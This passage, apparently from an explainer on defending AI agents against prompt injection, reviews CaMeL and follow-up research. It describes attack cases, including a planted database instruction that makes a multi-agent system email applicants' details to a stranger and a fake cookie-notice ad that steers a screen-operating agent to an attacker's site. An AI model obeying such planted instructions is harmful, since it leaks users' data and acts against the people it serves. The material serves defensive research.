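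*Flowsh* (2026) tracks the origin of data when an agent runs shell commands. In one set of tests, it made tasks take 25% to 34% longer and use 24% to 55% more tokens. *APPA* (2026) helps an agent recover after a policy blocks it. It allowed none of 720 attacks, and the agent completed 64% to 77% of tasks, depending on the model and settings.

### Where the guarantee has gaps

Schmidt Sciences, which funded some of the work on CaMeL, wrote in *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that the system blocked all known prompt injection attacks. CaMeL's developers were more cautious, writing in a passage Willison quotes that prompt injection is "not fully solved" and that users have to write and maintain the policies. Later research has found more specific problems.

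CaMeL can fail when agents give work to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database held a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to a stranger. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both handled this text safely as data. But the coordinator then put the summary inside its request to the third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and leaked the data, even though all three agents had kept to CaMeL's rules.

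The proposed remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains outside data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent, and none succeeded with the proposed remedy. These figures are averages over five models of very different strength. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. The benchmark therefore can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds for a model like GPT-5.5, though it can still measure CaMeL's drawbacks.

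Tracking data correctly is also difficult. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information revealed by a step that a program skips. Suppose a program changes a public value only if a secret balance is low. If the value stays the same, anyone who sees it learns that the balance is high, but the interpreter doesn't tag the value as secret because the step that would have changed it didn't run. The researchers designed a programming language for agents that closes such gaps, and proved its main security property with a proof checker. Attacks on an agent written in this language succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

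CaMeL also checks its policies one action at a time, as the program runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) added a check of the whole plan before it starts. This check can enforce rules about order, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model receives an example of the violation and can try again before the agent has done anything.

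Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because their next click usually depends on what they see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it could foresee. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

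An attacker could not add a step to those plans but could influence which branch the agent took. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. CaMeL's policies help little here because a policy can distinguish a payment from an email, but a click may do anything. The researchers tried having other software or a second model verify what was on the screen, which made the defence depend on a learned system's judgement again, and they found ways around both.

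CaMeL cannot establish whether a statement is true. If an email says that the head of department has approved a refund, the tags record that the claim came from an email. The policy can then block the refund or require confirmation, which is safe but leaves the decision to a person.

### Why restricting actions does not stop most jailbreaks

CaMeL trusts the user's request and protects it from interference by others, so it does not prevent jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. If a user asks for dangerous instructions, the privileged model's plan might have the single step of writing them and showing them to the user. CaMeL would not block this plan, because no outside text has interfered, every tag is correct, and the data goes only to the user.

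Restricting actions still helps when a user wants an agent to *do* something harmful. An agent without internet access cannot break into another company's computers, even if it is fully jailbroken. But it could still write the attack code for the user to run elsewhere.

Least privilege can protect information that a model gets from outside. If the bookshop never gives its chatbot the last chapter of an unpublished novel, no prompt can extract the ending. This fails for a famous novel, because the model probably learned the ending in pretraining, and software cannot revoke access to something stored in the weights. The bookshop then has to rely on the model to refuse and on any filter that reads the reply.
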